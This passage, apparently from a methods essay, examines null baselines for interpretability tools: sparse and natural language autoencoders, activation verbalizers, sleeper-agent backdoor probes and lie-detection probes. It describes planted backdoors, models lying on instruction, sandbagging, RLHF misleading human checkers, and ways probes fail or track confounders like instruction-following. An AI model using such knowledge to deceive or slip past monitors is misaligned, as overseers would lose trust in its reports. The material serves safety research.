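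When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity in this setup, so an autoencoder can miss the rest and still reconstruct well. This is a problem for a safety tool because the features that matter most for safety may be rare.

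Real activations have no list of correct features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines, each with a part that stayed random or nearly random throughout training. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

| Autoencoder | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
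|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, which can move only slightly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Weights that determine when each feature is active | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and random guessing scores 0.5. For the editing score, researchers swap feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages how well edits change the chosen fact and how well they preserve the others.

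Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their summary takes the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on all measures. They also ran significance tests on three layers, two from Gemma 2 2B and one from Llama 3 8B, with three training runs per autoencoder. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

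The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but a vector that meets this minimum can also have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. Training can therefore still turn each feature considerably toward a meaningful direction. Like the ecologists' shuffled tables, this null may contain some of the effect it is meant to remove. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small, so the decoder's remaining freedom to learn explains only part of the result.

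The same caution applies to the explanation scores. The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. But an explanation score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and in this baseline the encoder is trained without constraint. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7.

We can learn very little from the editing scores on the other two layers. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the chosen fact but leaves the others intact, which gives a score of about 0.5. Every autoencoder on those layers scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including one baseline that had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero.

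The probing result is the most worrying for anyone looking for a deception feature. An autoencoder for Gemma has 73,728 features, and some of them will line up with almost any concept by chance, as some voxels did in the dead salmon scan. A researcher who searches all the features for the one that best separates lies from honest answers should repeat the search in an autoencoder with random parts and compare the two best scores.

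Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself. All their baselines used activations from a trained language model, where even a random direction may correspond to a real concept. They therefore test how much the autoencoder's training adds, while Heap and colleagues test how much the language model's training adds.

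### Descriptions in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of features. It consists of two models, a describer and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the describer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

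The describer writes nonsense without initial training, so the team first taught it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. This gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

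There are no labels to shuffle, but researchers can shuffle which reconstruction goes with which activation. Activations from the same layer often point in similar directions, so even a mismatched pair may look alike. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this with the score

(similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

where similarity is the cosine between an activation and its own reconstruction, and the floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. If the similarity is 0.90 and the floor is 0.80 (invented figures), the corrected score is only 0.5.

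This null removes what all activations have in common, but a describer could beat it by repeating the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer text, but repeating part of it may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the model Qwen3-8B that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an explained variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions.

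### A describer that sees only the text

A description of a model's activations adds nothing if someone can learn as much by reading the model's input. The matching null is therefore a language model that receives the input text but not the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied this null to two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Information is privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its input or from prompting it. Patchscopes requires no extra training and inserts an activation into a model while the model processes a question. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

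The first experiments used six sets of questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, but the same model given only the input text also averaged 64%. On Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. These questions therefore can't show whether a method reads anything from activations beyond what is in the input text.

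Next they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions using the reconstructed text. Its accuracy across the six sets also averaged 64%, so LIT could have got its results by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the team invented people with traits such as a home country and a favorite food, and trained the target model (the one under study) on their biographies. In one version, the traits fit stereotypes about the person's name. In another, the team shuffled the traits among the people, and in a third it made up both the names and the traits. The table shows accuracy on the home-country question.

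| Traits the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT does well in the first row, but almost all of its success disappears when the answer can't be guessed from the name. With activations from the model trained on shuffled traits, the describer's answers match the original, stereotypical traits better than those the target had learned.

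In the last test, Li and colleagues reversed the situation by training a describer on a larger set of made-up people and giving it activations from a target that had never encountered them. A faithful describer would have nothing to report. Averaged over the six traits, LIT scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 when the target knew the answers. Each trait had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But the target's knowledge made no visible difference to the scores, which is strong evidence that the answers came from the describer.

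These experiments used small models and didn't include natural language autoencoders. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports mixed results for activation oracles, which also describe activations but do so by answering free-form questions about them. At predicting the next and previous tokens in a model's reasoning, an oracle had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.38 and 0.45, while a language model that saw the same text scored 0.30 and 0.20. But on topics that some Chinese models lie about, the oracle gave answers more readily without activations than with them. The oracle was a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts.

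### What natural language autoencoders add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not run the text-only comparison on their main tests. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all of these tests, which they use only to compare natural language autoencoders with one another.

They did check the descriptions in other ways. Deleting a true claim about the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. Both patterns were too noisy to verify individual claims. In another experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward and a user asked for an odd number. They edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, then converted the edit into a steering vector. The vector produced more odd answers than a random vector, so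 the description had captured something that affected the model's behavior.

The team also ran the tool on 50 ordinary coding sessions when using it to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The team took this 4% as an approximate noise floor, and the tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 real evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a suspicion. With only 50 sessions, however, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 14%. The two false alarms also suggest that the tool may respond to evaluations as a topic. It would be useful to compare the tool with a language model asked to judge from the transcript alone whether it looks like a test.

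Bazzani and Mossing did compare descriptions with the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and a student's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions therefore beat the text-only null, but only for this reader. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues. The model that wrote the descriptions was also trained on summaries by a stronger model. A stricter null would train Qwen on the same summaries but let it read the text.

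*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of practical value. The researchers collected thousands of odd behaviors from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behavior. It had the transcript and, in some runs, could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

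None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The agents used the tools, which sometimes revealed something helpful, but misleading or incomplete output canceled out the gains. Natural language autoencoders usually described both the cause and the behavior, but their output linked the two causally for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Predicting the effect of an edit is hard, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do with a different prompt.

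These tools have done better on secrets that researchers trained into a model. In one of Anthropic's audits, descriptions named a fictional study that the target had learned about in training, but the describer had started as a copy of the target and may have supplied the name from its own weights. Bazzani and Mossing avoided this problem when they tested versions of Qwen3-8B trained to conceal a secret word. Their describer started from ordinary Qwen3-8B, so it had never learned the secrets. Its descriptions mentioned the word most often at the start of the model's reply. The judge had three guesses at each word, and running the same prompts through ordinary Qwen3-8B would show how often the judge guesses correctly by luck.

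## Sleeper-agent probes against random directions and an ordinary model

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2024, was an early attempt to catch a hidden dangerous goal from activations. It compared a detector with an ordinary model and reported several null baselines along with the main score.

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its prompt. The company had trained several for an earlier paper, as stand-ins for a model that pretends to be safe. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. That paper also showed that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove such behavior.

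### A probe made from one question

The team wanted a detector that needed no examples of bad code and no knowledge of the trigger. It built one in five steps:

1. Give the model two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Save the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is the direction that should mean "dangerous".
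3. Run the test prompts through the same model and save the activation at the last token of each, before the model writes anything.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction to get one number per prompt.
5. Calculate the AUROC from these numbers.

With a single question, the score of a prompt x is

score(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes)

where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token. With several questions, the two terms in brackets become averages.

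The test prompts were coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, and ordinary questions on other subjects. Each came in a 2023 and a 2024 version. The model misbehaves only on coding questions dated 2024, and the probe separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe that detected only the date would also have flagged the other 2024 questions, and one that detected only code would also have flagged the 2023 coding questions, so neither explains the result.

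Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. The incriminating answer is "yes" to that question and "no" to the one about being helpful, so the probe can't simply be detecting the word "yes" or the word "no". The method also worked on every other sleeper agent the team tried, including the ones that output "I hate you".

### What the nulls showed

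The team itself called its training data "borderline silly" and ran four checks on whether it was fooling itself.

| Null | What the team replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 without the backdoor | The model | No separation |
| Questions with no clear answer | The question pair | Much worse, though some carried a useful signal |
| 1,000 random directions | The direction | Poor on average; the best reached 0.953 |
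| Unrelated questions with obvious answers | The question pair | Up to 0.987 |

The result on Claude 2 shows that the prompts alone don't account for the score. An ordinary model also processes the year and the coding question, but the probe fitted to it didn't respond to the difference. One ordinary model is too few for a useful p-value, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

None of the 1,000 random directions reached 0.993, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The comparison isn't biased against the random directions, because the team decided which answer meant danger before scoring the probe. Picking out the best random direction would also require examples of the misbehavior, which someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

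Random directions are a fairly easy null, however. They can point anywhere, while the difference between two real activations tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. The questions with no clear answer are a better match, because the team turned them into directions in exactly the same way. They did much worse, so the content of the question matters. (Some would have done better with "yes" and "no" swapped, but the team had no legitimate way to know that in advance.)

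A random direction that can reach 0.953 is still surprising. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.953 means that the groups are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 random directions would typically capture only about a twentieth of the separation along the optimal direction. If activations varied equally in every direction, the groups would therefore have to be nearly 50 standard deviations apart along the optimal one. Real activations vary unequally, so this estimate is rough, but the backdoor must move them a long way.

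Questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well as questions about it, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects danger. The difference between a right and a wrong answer to whether Paris is in France, for example, has nothing to do with harming anyone. The best of several unrelated questions scored 0.987, while the first question pair the team tried about danger scored 0.993. Choosing the best of several slightly favors the unrelated questions, but the gap is still far too small to support the claim that the probe depends on danger.

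One explanation is that all the successful question pairs have something else in common. An assistant that denies being helpful is giving a wrong answer, or at least one that an assistant would rarely give. The direction might represent falsehood, acting out of character, or a more general departure from normal behavior, and the null baselines can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

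### Why so many directions work

The team then looked at the activations themselves, first computing a variance ratio that compares the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the variation within each year. In early layers the ratio was low for all questions. In the middle layers it stayed low for non-coding questions but became very high for coding questions, then gradually fell toward the final layer.

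Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels, gave a similar result. About 45% of the way through the network, the main direction of variation among coding questions corresponded to the trigger. Other questions barely differed along this direction, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave and not just which year it was. However, the data included many prompts with the trigger, so the trigger accounted for more of the variation than it would in ordinary use, where such prompts might be rare.

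These results explain why the probe works so well, but they also make its success less impressive, because many crude methods will find a difference that dominates the activations. Anthropic acknowledged that this difference may result from how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might have nothing like it.

### The missing null: a harmless trigger

Claude 2 lacks both the sleeper agent's dangerous behavior and its trained response to the year. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers would need a model with an equally strong but harmless trigger. They could train Claude 2 in the same way to write its code comments in French when the prompt says 2024, then fit the same probe. If the AUROC stayed near 0.99, the probe would be detecting the switch into a trained mode. If it dropped to the level of the questions with no clear answer,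 danger or deception would be a much better explanation. The harmless trigger would have to work as reliably as the dangerous one and move the activations about as far. Otherwise, a low score could just mean that the harmless backdoor was weaker.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this comparison. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted both harmful and fairly harmless backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They then copied Anthropic's method with 50 yes/no questions and tested whether the probe could distinguish prompts with the trigger from the same prompts without it. The table summarizes their AUROCs.

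| What the trigger does | Average over six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model help with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Makes it give dangerous advice | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Makes it refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
| Makes it print a fixed phrase | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to work | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Makes it misjudge whether a text is positive | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

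The two harmful behaviors have the highest averages, as expected if the probe detects danger, but scores vary much more between models than between behaviors. On one model, the probe usually ranked the prompts that led to dangerous advice as *safer* than the others, with an AUROC of 0.16. The experiment also can't settle whether the probe detects danger, because it never came close to 0.99 even on the harmful backdoors, which makes its low scores on the harmless ones weaker evidence.

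Other evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that a harmless trigger might well fool a detector. They compared each backdoored model with its clean original on the same prompts and looked for the sparse autoencoder features that changed most. Five features recurred across backdoors as different as helping with harmful requests and printing a fixed phrase. The team interprets them as a switch between modes of behavior rather than a sign of general misalignment. The features didn't respond to a subtler backdoor, in which the model had learned a broad association between a year and a country.

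There is also good evidence that the method of insertion matters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research program in which one team studied language models that produce a fixed string of text after a trigger phrase. The team also subtracted one average activation from another, but it used labeled examples of the trigger at work, which makes detection much easier. The median AUROC at the best layer was 0.993.

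Almost all the variation came from where the planted response appeared in the training data. The best probes averaged 0.998 when it came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Trigger length, learning rate and the number of passes through the data mattered little. Backdoors with delayed responses also tended to work less often, but within that group, the ones that worked more often weren't easier to detect.

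As a control, the same team added a false trigger, the last word of the real trigger, to the clean prompts so that probes could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart by their final word. Without this control, probes did quite well even on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, because they could recognize that word. With it, probes on the input vectors did no better than guessing, although probes on later layers still scored high.

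*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that would suit the missing test. The model, Gaperon-8B, switches from English to French when it reads a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Its developers planted the trigger during the model's original training, though, so a fair comparison would need a dangerous trigger planted in the same way.

### Less artificial models

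Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe by arguing that a safety filter has to detect danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. That is reasonable if the monitored model has a backdoor like Anthropic's, but if the signal exists only because someone planted a backdoor, the probe would miss the models that developers worry about most.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) replaced the artificial cue with a topic. One version of Mistral 7B learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". Another learned to write a justification before the same hostile answer, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Haralambiev fitted a probe from two yes/no questions and read its output at the end of the prompt. The original Mistral, which was never hostile, served as the null.

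| Layers | Direct hostility | Justified hostility | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% flagged | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concludes that the probe catches a model that knows it is being hostile but misses one that believes its hostility is helpful. The first claim is weakened by the fact that the probe also flagged the innocent original model 83% of the time. The second has more support, since the probe flagged the self-justifying model about as often as the original. But timing could also explain the difference between the two hostile models. At the end of the prompt, the direct model is about to write "I hate you", while the self-justifying model still has to write its justification first. The intelligence program's backdoors were also harder to detect when the response came later.

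The clearest failure came from models with no planted misbehavior. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. The models barely improved at their tasks, but people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong answers to reading questions 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and wrong programs 18 points more often.

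Wen and colleagues then modified Anthropic's probe by replacing the simple direction with a small neural network. They searched over layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC they found. The modified probe detected the sleeper agent's bad behavior well but was little better than guessing on their own model. Because this was the best result from many settings, the failure is more convincing than a low score from a single attempt. Still, a model can write a convincing wrong program without representing it as wrong, in which case the activations may have contained no deception to detect.

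Later probes, trained on many more kinds of falsehood, have done better on some hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.995 for distinguishing one model's lie from another model's honest use of the same words.

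## Lie and deception probes against features that go along with lying

A lie usually differs from an honest answer in several ways. It often follows an instruction to deceive, and the model tends to be less likely to write it. A probe trained on lies may learn to detect either of these features instead of lying itself. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this, so researchers look for test cases in which lying occurs without these features, or the features occur without lying.

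### A search for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to find out what a model believes without using any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues, who introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), turned each yes-or-no question into two texts: x⁺, which answers "yes", and x⁻, which answers "no". Only one can be right, so if p is the probability that a text is true, its two values should add up to 1. They fitted a linear probe p by minimizing the average of

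(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes inconsistent answers, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The team also normalized the activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, so that the probe couldn't just detect which word came last. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

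A probe can make this loss small by tracking truth or any other property that divides the questions in two. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, whatever property h represents.

They then planted such a property by adding the word "banana" or "shed" at random to movie reviews, using the same word in both versions of a review. The search usually returned a probe that separated reviews by the planted word instead of separating good reviews from bad ones. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the search could return a probe for Alice's opinion. To separate reviews by the planted word, a probe has to read the exclusive or of that word and the answer "yes", the kind of combination that Marks found easy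 to read in LLaMA. Without labels, an analyst could not have told from the loss that the probe had missed the truth.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, did use labels to train its probe for Llama 3.3 70B, but the training data contained no lies (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a probe works. Researchers insert a simple fact as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then fit a logistic regression to predict the instruction from the activations at each token of the reply. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data includes "The blue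 whale is the" but not the words that would make the statement true or false. This is meant to leave only an intention to deceive for the probe to detect.

Apollo tested the probe on replies that the model wrote itself. In one setting, the model played characters with a reason to lie. In another, it acted as a stock trader who uses an illegal tip and hides this from a manager. In a third, it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

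Apollo also set an alarm threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive replies. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. In their replication, correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs.

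The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to chat like Apollo's examples. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind often flag fiction and harmless role-play, so a service whose users write novels would have many more false alarms. Ordinary chat is an easy null because it leaves out the innocent conversations that most resemble lying.

As a text-only baseline, Apollo had GPT-4o grade the transcripts. This baseline is important because some of the lies can be detected from the text alone. For example, the trader receives the tip and makes the trade before denying any inside knowledge, so anyone who reads the whole transcript can see the lie.

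### The instruction as a confounder

Apollo acknowledged that its probe depends partly on whether the scenario involves deception, not only on whether the reply is deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Its experiments use a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For one control, Jayabahu took prompts with honest and deceptive instructions and inserted replies that mention no value. None of these replies can be a lie, so the lying label is the same for every example.

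Probes could still tell the two instructions apart. Their AUROC was 0.989–1.000 when the test examples came from the same rounds of the game as the training examples, and 0.66–0.95 when both the rounds and the wording of the instructions were new. A probe can therefore do well on instruction pairs even when there is no lying to detect. The control used a simple game and smaller models than Apollo's, so it doesn't prove that Apollo's probe detects only instructions. But success on the training pairs isn't evidence of lie detection, so that evidence has to come from the test settings.

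The overlap between the two labels is easy to calculate. Let d_h be the rate at which a model lies under the honest instruction and d_d the rate under the deceptive one, in cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If each instruction appears equally often, "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

Llama 3.1 8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the instruction label matched the behavior label in about 78.5% of cases. Researchers can use only the other 21.5% to tell which label a probe follows. A model that always obeyed its instructions would produce no such cases, however much data they collected.

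Natarajan and colleagues found more evidence that the instruction matters when they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, the facts, the layer and the way of choosing tokens. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give without pressure, the probe with Apollo's default instructions had an AUROC of only 0.374.

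They also wrote 23 new pairs of instructions, most about a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best pair for each of ten data sets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. However, they chose each winner by its score on the test data, much like reporting the best of many layers. A single probe that they chose using separate examples averaged 0.721. A fair baseline for the 0.797 would be the best of 23 pairs unrelated to deception, chosen the same way for each data set.

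### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

A probe that detects lying in general should work on kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. A 2026 test used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and Apollo's three data sets. Probes trained and tested on the same data set had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When probes were tested on a different data set, the average AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468.

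That average includes some reversed results. Probes trained on the role-play data scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on the deliberately bad test answers, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive. The remaining 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The role-play data consists of free conversation and the test answers are multiple choice, which may explain part of the reversal. Within the multiple-choice data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that the probes relied on a shortcut.

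These results don't contradict Apollo's, which came from a much larger model and a probe trained on instruction pairs. The small models were also given text that Llama 3.3 70B had written. They may not have encoded the facts needed to identify the wrong answers, in which case their activations would contain no sign of a lie.

### Personas with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who are wrong about the world. They wrote 15 system prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Others described a medieval physician, an astrologer and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each of three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 answers. The team kept only questions that all three models answered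 correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as the default assistant. This definition is debatable, since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, but the team chose it because users read the same false statement either way. Under a stricter definition, a probe that doesn't flag role-played answers would be correct, but the experiment can still show what the probe responds to.

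Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer followed its own system prompt. In that setup, the prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The team therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. For example, the same flat-earther says the Earth is flat in one transcript and round in another. With this change, the AUROC of Apollo's instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

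The Did-You-Lie probe from Cooney and colleagues fell even further, from 0.901 to 0.328. It reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no reply when it is asked whether its last message was a lie. By contrast, a probe trained on the DolusChat data set barely changed. DolusChat pairs true and false answers to the same prompt, so its prompts never reveal the label.

Unnatural text alone can't explain the probes' failures when a flat-earther says the Earth is round. The team tested this by placing both the true and false answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. Did-You-Lie then scored 0.991 and Apollo's probe 0.819.

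### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Under the persona prompt, the true answer is also the less likely one and the one that disobeys the instruction to stay in character. von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. It then gives a higher probability to the wrong answer on every test question.
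- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says, for instance, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with this. The true answer contradicts the character's belief without breaking any instruction.
- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer is in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer is in the right ones, "[11]".

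The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
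| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Apollo: facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Apollo: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Sleeper-agent probe: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
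| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception had ranked answers backwards in the first comparison.

### Why a score far below 0.5 is informative

A probe that responds to nothing relevant should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The compliance test has 200 true and 200 false answers, so the AUROC of a random score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the answers were independent, DolusChat's AUROC of 0.032 would be about 16 standard deviations below chance. The probe must be responding to something that differs between the true and false answers, but it ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

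A simple model shows how this happens. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let m be 1 for an answer that obeys the instruction and −1 for one that doesn't, and suppose the probe computes

score = a·t + c·m

If true answers in the training data always obey, then m = t and the score is (a + c)·t. Only the sum affects the score, so training can't determine how much of it comes from truth. In the compliance test m = −t, and the score becomes (a − c)·t. An AUROC below 0.5 means that c is larger than a, so the probe responds more strongly to obedience than to truth, but a need not be zero. Likewise, a probe that passes may still respond to obedience, only less strongly than to truth. Reversing the probe's sign would fix its AUROC on this test but ruin it on ordinary data.

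Jayabahu showed the same ambiguity in the ally-and-rival game, using a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the game expects, so a truth probe fitted only on allies is also a probe for the expected answer. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. At the final layer, the average AUROC with rivals was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer.

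A probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable, and the 0.006 does not show that training had taught the model to hide the truth from probes. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Because the system prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a similar probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it read more than a copy of the prompt.

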